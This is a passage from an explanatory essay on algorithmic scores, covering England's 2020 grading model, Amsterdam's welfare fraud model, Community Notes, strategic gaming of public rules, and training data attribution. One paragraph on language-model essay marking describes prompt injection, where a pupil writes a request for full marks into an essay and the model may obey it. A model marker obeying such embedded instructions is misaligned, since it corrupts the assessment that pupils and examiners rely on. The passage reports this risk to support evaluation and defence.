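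Most pupils could have followed this outline, but they had little time to study the details. In July HEPI's *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020) warned that the model might overrule as many as 30% of the schools' grades, while its details "remain obscure". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reports that the regulators published the technical documents only on results day. They had been short of time, did not want to make pupils anxious, and worried about how earlier publication might affect the grades schools submitted.

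On 13 August pupils received their A-level results, which decide who gets into university. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that the model had lowered 39.1% of the schools' grades and raised 2.26%.

Ofqual's documents also showed how often the model had been wrong in tests. Duong, a parent who had warned of the model's flaws, notes in *How bad were Ofqual’s grades* that Ofqual's best model failed to match the exam grade in about 35% of cases in A-level biology and 50% in French. It did worse with small groups, with an error rate of about 45% for a biology class of 24. Exam grades are not fully reliable either. Duong cites Ofqual's estimate that a grade from 2018 had a 96% chance of being correct in maths but only 61% in English language. Duong argues that people needed the error rates before the results came out so that they could debate whether to use the model.

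People could also object to a specific rule. For groups of five or fewer pupils, Ofqual used the schools' own grades. Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* says that this favoured independent schools, while pupils in large state-school classes were more likely to have their grades lowered. On 14 August, lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old pupil, wrote to Ofqual threatening legal action. Parfitt-Ford was happy with his own results, according to Foxglove, the campaign group that supported him. More than 250,000 people had signed his petition against the model. Monckton Chambers' *New term and summer round-up* describes a second legal claim, brought on the grounds that pupils had no adequate way to appeal.

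The government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August, so no court had to decide. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* says the model had produced anomalies Ofqual had not anticipated and more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Each pupil would now get the higher of the school's grade and the model's. Ofqual's chair apologised publicly, as Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* notes.

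The details of the rule probably mattered less than its results. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used somewhat different models, and all three also went back to the schools' grades. Pupils who had missed a university place could be angry without understanding the formula. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks a key cause of the anger was the belief that the models had put poorer pupils at a disadvantage, although the regulators' analyses found that gaps between groups had not widened.

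Public anger quickly got rid of the model but could not produce more accurate grades. About 38% of the schools' grades were A or A*, compared with 28% of the model's, so the reversal brought back the inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. Duong notes that some teachers had already lowered their pupils' grades to match their school's past results, and those pupils might have no way to appeal.

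### Amsterdam: a readable model that the city stopped

Amsterdam did much of what supporters of readable models recommend. It built a model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a wrong choice can harm an applicant even if she eventually gets her money. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each fact using a curve that people can read, then adds up the scores. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

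Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Amsterdam's meetings with the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's comments led the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the project, arguing that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city carried on, because the council could only advise.

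City staff then tested the model on past applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
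| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it used the second row, which showed that non-Dutch applicants were worse off. On the measure in the third row, Dutch applicants were worse off, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants flagged had done nothing wrong. The curves could not have shown either disparity, because nationality was not one of the 15 facts. The staff had to compare the results for each group, which they could also have done if a neural network had produced the scores.

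The city tried to fix the bias by giving some past cases more weight when it retrained the model. In tests, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing cases.

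In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, he later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such a large bias. The city had found and corrected the fault without waiting for an applicant to complain. But it went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

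Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, another disparity that the city had not looked for. The city gave the journalists its code, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

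Public descriptions of a model can also be out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model chooses cases better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The description does not explain why the city stopped using the model.

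### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to posts. Far more of its workings are public than those of the three systems above. Its scoring model uses matrix factorisation, which describes each rater and each note with a few numbers.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core formula. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts it as

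r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

The baseline μ is the same for all ratings. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who rate generously. The note term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after the model allows for their generosity and point of view. X uses this number to decide whether to show the note.

The last part multiplies the rater's position fᵤ by the note's position fₙ. Each position is a number on a line. The model estimates a rater's position from the ratings alone, placing people who tend to agree near each other. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it.

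Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. Three-quarters of each camp like note A. Everyone in the large camp likes note B, but nobody in the small one does.

| | Large camp (80 raters) | Small camp (20 raters) | Overall approval | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Note B | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 |

B would win a simple vote. To get the note terms, ignore the baseline and the rater terms, and put the large camp at position +1 and the small one at −1. The model then has to satisfy two equations for B:

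note term + note position = 1 (large camp)

note term − note position = 0 (small camp)

Adding B's two equations gives 2 × note term = 1, so its note term and position are both 0.5. In the model, half of the large camp's approval comes from B being on its side. For A, both equations equal 0.75, so its position is 0 and its note term is 0.75, which is higher than B's even though fewer people like A.

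The note term is therefore the rating the model would predict from someone in the middle, at position zero. In this example, it depends on where the middle is but not on the size of a camp. If the large camp were at +0.5 instead of +1, the middle would be closer to it and B's note term would rise to 0.67, still less than A's.

On X, a note typically needs a note term above 0.40 to appear. B's 0.5 might not be enough, because the baseline and rater terms account for part of each rating in the full formula. If they accounted for 0.2 here, A's note term would be 0.55 and B's would be 0.3, so only A would appear.

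The full model finds all of its numbers together by minimising

Σ [ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λᵢ(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + λf(fᵤ² + fₙ²) ]

over all the ratings. The first part is the squared error of each prediction. The other parts are penalties that pull the numbers towards zero, so that the model does not draw strong conclusions from a few ratings. The constants λᵢ and λf set the size of the penalties.

By January 2025 the system had about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of the notes counted as helpful, 4.0% counted as unhelpful, and the rest needed more ratings.

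### What outsiders can do with the code and data

X publishes the ratings after 48 hours but not the note terms and positions, so researchers have to run its public code to recover them. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) ran both the December 2022 and May 2025 versions of the algorithm for every week from June 2022 to May 2023. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used the code to measure how helpful raters found each note and how much it divided them.

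Such reruns can also test whether X uses the code it publishes. The near-perfect match between X's results and the rerun in *Request a Note* is strong evidence that it does. The teachers' expert in Houston could not run such a test. In both EVAAS and Community Notes, a single score is hard to check because one change in the data can affect everybody's results. But outsiders can check Community Notes because they have all the data, even though very few of them could follow the calculation by hand.

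Selvam and colleagues used the public code and data to show that a coordinated group could make a note appear to have support from both sides, and X has added defences against this. X's quick response is less surprising because four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X and another had been an intern there. An outsider who found a fault might have to persuade X to fix it, since publishing the code does not oblige X to do so.

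The algorithm has also become harder to follow as X has improved it. The 2025 version filters raters by reputation in several rounds, looks for harassment and estimates how uncertain its results are. X has also added checks for groups of raters who act together, predictions of whether a note's status will change, and a waiting period to collect more ratings for notes that provisionally count as helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* adopts only one of the 2025 improvements, a more stable way to start the calculation. Someone who understands the core formula understands the main idea of the system, but could still be wrong about whether a particular note will appear.

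### Why publishing the code of X's feed achieved less

X has also published much of the code for its main feed, but outsiders cannot rerun the feed in the same way. When someone opens the app, the system collects about 1,700 posts, uses machine-learning models to predict how the person will react to each, removes unsuitable posts and mixes the rest with advertisements.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* examined the 2025 release of about 615,000 lines of code. The researchers started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They found 13 dead ends, where the system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released.

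They also sorted the parts by how much an outsider could learn about them. Some parts are completely visible, such as a formula that converts a reputation score to a scale from 0 to 100. For others, the code is visible but the settings may differ. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that a user does not follow by 0.75, but X can use another number without changing the public code. For the least visible parts, outsiders can see only that the system calls another service, or only the name of a component. The parts that rank and filter posts are mostly in these last two groups, and X's use of its language model Grok has made the problem worse.

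The release can mislead even careful readers. It still contains code from 2023 that the 2025 system does not use, including 36 references to settings. A reader who did not check whether the code was in use could spend weeks studying rules that no longer affect the feed.

If X released the missing models and data, most users still could not read the neural networks. But researchers could change one thing about a post, run the system again and see whether the post's rank changed. They could also compare the results with real feeds to check whether X was using the public code. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data to study the risks of large platforms, although it does not mention source code.

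Few people may read code even when it is available. The audit cites a 2025 review of 176 studies of algorithms. Only one of those studies had inspected source code directly.

### Which corrections needed a readable rule?

A judge forced Houston's school district to act by finding that it could not fairly dismiss teachers over scores they had no way to test. The teachers did not need a readable rule to win, and having one would not have been enough to let them check their scores. A complex model might have met the court's standard if the teachers' experts could have rerun it with the full data.

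In England, a readable rule gave critics better arguments. They could explain why a strong pupil at a school with weak past results might lose a grade, and why a class of five was treated differently from a class of 25. But the government backed down because so many people were angry about the results. Publishing the rule in the spring might have helped more, because Ofqual could still have changed it.

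Although Amsterdam's model was readable, the city needed data on the results for each group to find the bias, and an official willing to stop the project. The Participation Council helped to remove some of the facts the model used, but it needed only a list of them to do that. Researchers found the weakness in Community Notes because they had the code and data, and X chose to fix it.

A readable rule matters more when one person wants to correct her own score without an expert or a lawyer. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging rule, the Australians with wrongful benefit debts needed only their own income figures and simple arithmetic to challenge them. A Houston teacher with the EVAAS formula would still have lacked the other pupils' test results needed to check her score, and a Community Notes contributor needs a computer and millions of other people's ratings. Even a person who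 can do the calculation needs someone with a duty to correct the mistake, as the man who disputed his address date with SCHUFA discovered.

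## Does a simple public score still measure what it should?

A simple public score can stay valid if a few facts capture most of what its makers want to measure and people can't easily fake those facts. Loan repayment comes closer to meeting these conditions than essay quality does. A short rule always leaves something out, and once people know the rule, they can change their behaviour or answers to raise their scores.

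### What a short rule leaves out

SCHUFA's twelve criteria leave out income and savings. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, under certain assumptions, such omissions make a rule less accurate and less fair to disadvantaged people.

One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays to keep its ranking simple. Suppose 100 people apply from well-funded schools and 100 from poorly funded ones. Ability depends only on grades and the essay, but fewer applicants from poorly funded schools have good grades or strong essays.

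| Grades | Essay | Ability | Applicants from well-funded schools | Applicants from poorly funded schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Good | Weak | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| Poor | Strong | 50 | 15 | 25 |
| Poor | Weak | 20 | 10 | 50 |

If the college ignores essays, the 100 applicants with good grades all look the same. Their average ability is 75, and 25 of them come from poorly funded schools. The college has 50 places and draws lots, so it can expect to admit 12 or 13 of those 25.

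It could do better by first admitting the ten applicants from poorly funded schools who have both good grades and strong essays, then drawing lots among the other 90 for the remaining 40 places. The average ability of those admitted would rise to 76.7, and about 17 of the 50 places would go to applicants from poorly funded schools.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement is always possible for a large class of simple rules. These rules sort people into groups using some facts and ignoring others, then give everyone in a group the group's average score. Small decision trees work this way, as does any rule that drops a fact and averages over it. For each of these rules, there is a more complex rule that does at least as well on both the average ability of those admitted and the share who are disadvantaged, for any number of places. For some number of places, it does better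 on both.

The proof relies on finding a group that contains disadvantaged people of above-average ability or advantaged people of below-average ability. Moving some of them into a separate group improves the ranking. The hard part is showing that such a move always exists, even when each mixed group contains only advantaged or only disadvantaged people.

A further theorem shows that simplifying a rule can create a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with good grades, average ability is 76 for those from well-funded schools and 72 for those from poorly funded ones. If the college ignores essays and cares only about accuracy, it should therefore give all 50 places to applicants from well-funded schools. If it read the essays, knowing the type of school would not improve its estimate of an applicant's ability.

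| How the college fills 50 places | Average ability | Places for applicants from poorly funded schools |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75 | 12.5 |
| Grades, but first the ten strongest applicants from poorly funded schools | 76.7 | 16.7 |
| Grades and type of school, for accuracy alone | 76 | 0 |
| Grades and essays, with the same rule for everyone | 90 | 10 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment on hiring by Agan and Starr. When some places in the United States barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race as a stand-in.

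### How far the theorem reaches

The last row of the table shows why the theorem is a weak argument for simply switching to a more accurate model. Reading the essays and treating everyone alike gives by far the highest average ability, but it admits fewer applicants from poorly funded schools than grades alone. The rule that improves on grades alone in both respects treats applicants from the two types of school differently. A college may be free to do that, but a lender usually can't treat applicants differently by race or sex. The improved rule is only one line longer than the original, so the college could still publish it and applicants could still follow it.

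The theorem also requires the disadvantage to hold at every level, so a lower average is not enough. In the first table, the number of applicants from well-funded schools for each one from a poorly funded school rises with ability, from 0.2 at the lowest level to 0.6, 2.3 and finally 4 at the highest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which the disadvantaged group has a slightly lower average but supplies more of the very best applicants. There, one rule that ignores a fact cannot be improved in both respects.

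The theorem compares simple rules with the true ability of each kind of applicant, which no college or lender knows. A complex model has to estimate that ability from past cases and may get it wrong. The theorem also doesn't show how large the loss from using a simple rule is, and on loan data the loss of accuracy is usually small.

The theorem does not cover scorecards like SCHUFA's, because a scorecard total need not equal the average true value of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such sums.

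### Marking essays by what a computer can count

Leaving out facts does far more damage when the important ones are hard to put in a table. Early essay-marking programs, for example, had to rely on things they could count. Project Essay Grade, from 1966, used a linear regression to predict human marks from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). Later systems, such as e-rater from the testing organisation ETS, used more features and agreed well with human markers on essays like those they were trained on, but often did poorly on other kinds.

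That agreement came from essays whose writers were trying to write well. Such writers tend to write longer essays with a wider vocabulary when they have more to say, so counting words can predict a mark without measuring the argument. Les Perelman, a retired professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that an essay can be long and use a wide vocabulary without making an argument. His BABEL Generator writes grammatical nonsense in under two seconds. Engadget (2014) quotes a sample: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent."

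Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that one of these essays scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a writing tutor that used the same technology as the second marker of a business school entrance test. On his *BABEL Generator* page, Perelman reports consistently high scores on every system he tried, including e-rater, which gives one of the two marks for each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, an American test for postgraduate admission. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center says e-rater favours long essays, many paragraphs and rare words, and misses some glaring grammatical mistakes.

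ETS researchers accepted that nonsense essays might get unfairly high marks. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) built a detector for them, based partly on how coherent an essay's meaning is. Perelman replies in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that this solves a problem nobody has, since no pupil can run BABEL, his essay generator, during an exam. He built BABEL to show that pupils could add the features that earn high marks to any essay, however incoherent. A detector for computer-written nonsense may not catch a pupil who pads a weak argument with long words.

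People can follow a rule that scores essays by length and vocabulary, but the rule doesn't measure whether an essay is good. If human markers have to defend every mark to parents, they can drift towards the same rule, as Nguyen fears.

### Language models as markers

Neural networks take account of how words work together, and language models can mark an essay against written criteria without first seeing marked examples. Researchers usually compare their marks with human ones using quadratic weighted kappa:

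kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

If the average squared difference between a model's marks and a teacher's is 0.5, and pairing their marks at random would give 2, kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Squaring makes one error of three points count as much as nine errors of one point.

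Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most of the studies that used it reported values above 0.30. The studies differed too much for a meaningful average. Most of them tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, so the low values are weak evidence about current models. Still, the spread suggests that a good result elsewhere may not carry over to a school's own essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) likewise finds that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution.

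Results from Estonia are more encouraging. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,500 essays from trial runs of national exams. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, such as argument and punctuation, each worth up to three points. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Google the same criteria. The automated marks were about as good as those of human markers and tended to fall within the range of the human marks.

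That range can be wide. In Estonia's real upper secondary exam, a third person marks an essay if the first two marks differ by more than 30%, which happened with 8.5% of the 7,672 essays in 2024. Pupils appealed against 96 marks that year, and 60% of the appeals led to a higher mark. Pupils who appeal probably have better grounds than most, so this doesn't mean most marks are too low. But if human marks are this uncertain, a model that matches them may repeat the markers' mistakes.

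Language models also create a new way to cheat. A pupil can include an instruction in the essay, such as a request for full marks, and the model may follow it. Karjus and colleagues include this risk, called prompt injection, in their evaluation. A program that counts words would not follow such an instruction. Keeping the model secret offers little protection, because a pupil can try this without knowing how the model weighs argument against spelling. A teacher who reads the essay would notice an openly written instruction, and Karjus and colleagues want people to remain responsible for the final mark.

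A short rule based on countable features fails for essays even when no one cheats, because it doesn't measure the argument. Loan data have less of this problem. A missed payment is direct evidence about whether someone pays, and a lender can record it in a table without interpreting any text.

### When it pays to cheat

The study of how people respond to a known rule is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game in which a Jury publishes a rule and a Contestant then decides whether to change the facts about himself, weighing the benefit of passing against the money or effort the change would take.

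Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 70 points, approval is worth 100 euros to each applicant, and faking a point costs 30 euros. Someone with 67 points can pay 90 euros to reach 70 and come out 10 euros ahead. Someone with 66 would have to pay 120, so she doesn't cheat. Everyone with 67, 68 or 69 points cheats, and the lender approves them even though it meant to refuse them.

The lender can plan for this by raising the pass mark to 73. People with 69 points would then have to fake four points, which costs more than the loan is worth to them. Cheating is still worth the cost for people with 70, 71 or 72 points, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted. But these applicants deserved a loan anyway, and now they have to spend up to 90 euros on faking points to get it. Any who refuse to cheat are turned down.

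Raising the pass mark works only if faking costs everyone about the same. Otherwise, the score partly measures how cheaply people can cheat. An applicant with a true score of 64 who can fake points for 10 euros each will reach 73, while one with a true score of 70 who would have to pay 50 euros a point won't fake any and will be turned down.

*Strategic Classification* shows that finding even a roughly optimal rule can be NP-hard when the costs of gaming it follow no particular pattern, so no fast general method is known. For a natural class of costs, whoever sets the rule can get as close as they like to the best possible result.

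### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, many people could benefit from changing a family's poverty score. From 1994, municipal officials interviewed families at home, and a computer program used their answers about housing, utilities, education and the household to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people with a given score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Household surveys with no benefits at stake showed a smooth distribution of scores.

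Most of the cheating was in the recorded answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, the drop remained. They then flagged about 415,000 people in families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same place and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47 and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but the same supervisor and data-entry clerk handled their records, so officials had probably invented the answers.

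The drop was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians used eligibility to win votes. Weaker evidence indicated that the drop was smaller where more people read newspapers and more community organisations kept watch. Politicians had also exploited the system before the formula became public, by holding more interviews shortly before elections.

This is strong evidence that a known formula can ruin a score, but it is less clear that publication caused the damage. The government had given the formula to the people who entered the data and could gain votes by changing them. A lender that publishes its rule takes a smaller risk if applicants can't write their own payment records.

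### Rules built to resist cheating

The manipulation in Colombia was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to a figure cited by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They tried to build rules that still work when everybody knows them, and tested them on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya already used phone data to decide on small loans, and 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding.

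The researchers made an app that recorded how people used their phones, such as how often they called or sent texts. To learn how hard each phone habit was to fake, they paid people to change one habit at a time, for example with 3 shillings for every text sent in a week. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

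In their model, changing a habit by m units costs ½ × c × m², where c is larger for habits that are harder to fake. If the rule pays w for each unit, a person gains most by choosing m = w/c. One rule for recognising high earners took off 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035. In the model, a typical person would therefore send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts. The same rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but c for calls was 0.591, so a typical person would make only about one extra call.

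An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's normal habits. The resistant rule instead fits the habits that people will have after they respond to it. With one habit, it minimises

Σ [yᵢ − b − w(xᵢ + w/cᵢ)]²

where yᵢ is the right payment for person i, xᵢ is the person's normal behaviour and b is a constant. The term w/cᵢ is the expected faking. For high earners, the resistant rule cut the weight on outgoing texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and kept most of the weight on calls. It was no harder to read, since both rules used three habits.

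In the final test, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classed them as, say, high earners. They assigned people at random to an ordinary or a resistant rule, and either showed them the rule or kept it hidden. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments across three such tasks.

| Rule | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Resistant | $3.80 | $4.31 |

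Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report that openness raised error by only 8%, because they compare the resistant rule when shown with the ordinary rule when hidden. But the resistant rule was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one when both were hidden, and showing it raised its own error by 13%.

These rules were poor scores even before anyone tried to cheat, because phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cheating than about how to find high earners. It also lasted only weeks, whereas borrowers would have years to find easier ways to cheat. The researchers tried to allow for this by discussing ways to change each habit with the participants beforehand.

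The experiment also confirmed that some people are much better at gaming than others. People at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. A lender that publishes an easily faked rule would therefore favour people with more technical skill or free time.

### Would secrecy work better?

Secrecy offered some protection in Kenya. When people tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule paid for, although the results were noisy. But a lender that uses the same rule on millions of people can't count on keeping it hidden. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". If a rule leaks, the people who learn it first have an advantage, and honest applicants who follow the lender's official advice may never learn it.

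Companies often respond to cheating by retraining a secret model on newer data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how this can fail. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody cheated and 3,961 when people did. Retraining it once reduced the error to 626 and retraining it again reduced it to 8.4, but it took about a thousand rounds to reach 1.96. The rule designed to resist cheating had an error of 1.94 from the start, because the simulation told it exactly how hard it was to cheat. When the researchers overstated that difficulty, its error was 10.8.

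Some responses to a public rule are real improvements rather than cheating. Pupils who study harder because they know what an exam covers gain knowledge as well as marks. A borrower who starts paying her bills on time also becomes a better risk. By contrast, the Germans who now think about their SCHUFA score before changing provider may protect their points without becoming any more likely to repay.

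A lender can also choose facts that are hard to fake, such as a bank's own record of missed payments. Answers that nobody checks are among the easiest to fake. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey.

Some facts, such as the age of a bank account, are so hard to change that even honest people can't improve them. Scoring on such a fact protects the lender from cheating but gives the borrower nothing to work on, which defeats one of Vredenburgh's main reasons for publishing the rule. Paying on time is a better choice because it is hard to fake, open to almost anyone with enough money, and close to what the lender wants to predict. Any pupil can make an essay longer, but padding is easy and length is not close to what an essay score should measure.

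Given these replies, a public credit score can work if the lender relies mostly on records it can check and tests the score again after publishing it. Outsiders can help test it if they know the pass mark. In Colombia, a graph of how many people had each score was enough to reveal the drop at 47. A lender could publish the same graph every year, along with the share of borrowers at each score who later defaulted. If people with 80 points began to default more often than they had before the rule was published, anyone could see that a score of 80 no longer indicated the same risk.

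## Can a simple method say who contributed what?

A simple method can find the songs or texts in an AI model's training data that most resemble its output, but it can't show that the output depended on them. Methods that estimate this dependence are much harder to check, and for music they are not yet accurate enough to decide most artists' pay.

Suno, a company whose AI turns a short description into a song, has more than two million paying subscribers. In a court document, the company admitted training its AI on nearly every decent recording it could find on the open internet, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). To pay a songwriter in proportion to her contribution, someone has to give her songs an attribution score, a task researchers call training data attribution.

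### Matching words and sounds

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, built OLMoTrace to find passages in its chatbots' answers that appear word for word in their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Its index lists every starting point in the training text, ordered alphabetically by the words that follow, so the computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, judging by their length and how rare their words are, and shows up to ten documents for each.

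In one example, a chatbot writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The user can open a training document that contains the same words and often find the web page it came from. An author could check the match by reading the two texts side by side, but only if the developer makes the training data searchable, and many developers keep theirs secret.

Exact matching also loses a source when somebody changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets but poorly on longer ones, because each new name broke the match into pieces that also appeared in many other files.

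BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, ignores word order and counts shared words:

score = Σ rarity(w) × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + bL/A)]

rarity(w) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)]

The sum runs over the words w in the output. For each word, f is how often the document contains it, L is the document's length and A is the average length. N is the number of documents and n is how many of them contain the word. The constants k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word found in ten of them has a rarity of 4.6, and a word found in half of them has a rarity of 0.7. In a document of average length, the multiplier on a word's rarity is 1 if the word appears once, about 1.4 if it appears twice, and never more than 2.2. An author who had these counts could recompute her score with a calculator.

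Counting words doesn't work for music without lyrics, so researchers compare vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) turns short clips into vectors and searches more than five million training clips for those closest to a generated one. The researchers checked the results with human listeners. A musician can also compare a generated clip with its match by ear, but she can't check why the neural network that produces the vectors placed the two close together.

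Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. If a phrase appears in thousands of documents, the chatbot would probably have learned it without any one of them.

### Removing a song and training again

The direct way to measure a song's effect is to train the model again without it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, define the song's influence as

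ln P(output, all songs) − ln P(output, all songs except this one),

where P is the probability that the model produces the output after training on those songs. If removing a song cuts the probability of a melody from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the song's influence is ln 2, or 0.69. A songwriter can understand this definition, but she can't apply it without the data and the computers, and even the developer can't afford a new training run for every song.

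Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use gradients, lists that show how a small change to each of the model's settings would change its error on a piece of music. If the same changes reduce the error on both the training song and the output, learning from the song probably made the output more likely:

influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(song)

The two g's are the gradients, and H describes how the gradients change when the settings change. For a model with 8 billion settings, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

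*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known approximations, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by mixing its entries at random. It then treats the network as if it were a logistic regression, for which there is already a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. It averages the estimates over a handful of trained models to make them more stable.

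### Testing an attribution score

Park and colleagues also propose a way to test whether attribution scores are valid. Researchers train the model on many random subsets of the data and record how the output's probability changes. For each subset, they predict the result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The method passes if the predictions rank the subsets in nearly the same order as the measured results.

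Suppose a method gives songs A, B, C and D scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a generated melody.

| Songs used in training | Sum of scores | Probability of the melody after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 9% |
| A and C | 6 | 6% |
| B and D | 3 | 7% |
| C and D | 1 | 2% |

The method ranks the second and third subsets in the wrong order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for guessing, is 0.8. A real test requires 100 to 500 trained models.

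On standard image and language tasks, TRAK did as well as methods that need thousands of retrained models, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. Scores based on similarity were not useful for prediction, even when the examples chosen with them looked convincing.

Chance in training limits how well any method can measure contributions. Training usually starts from random settings and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same songs produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) keeps both the same, then works backwards through the training run to calculate how each example affects the result. For an image classifier, its predictions of the effect of removing a random 1% of the data had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better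 than guessing.

MAGIC works only for someone who can replay the training, and it needs a separate calculation for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many outputs at once, which a song-generating service with millions of users would need.

### Stating a fact and changing the model

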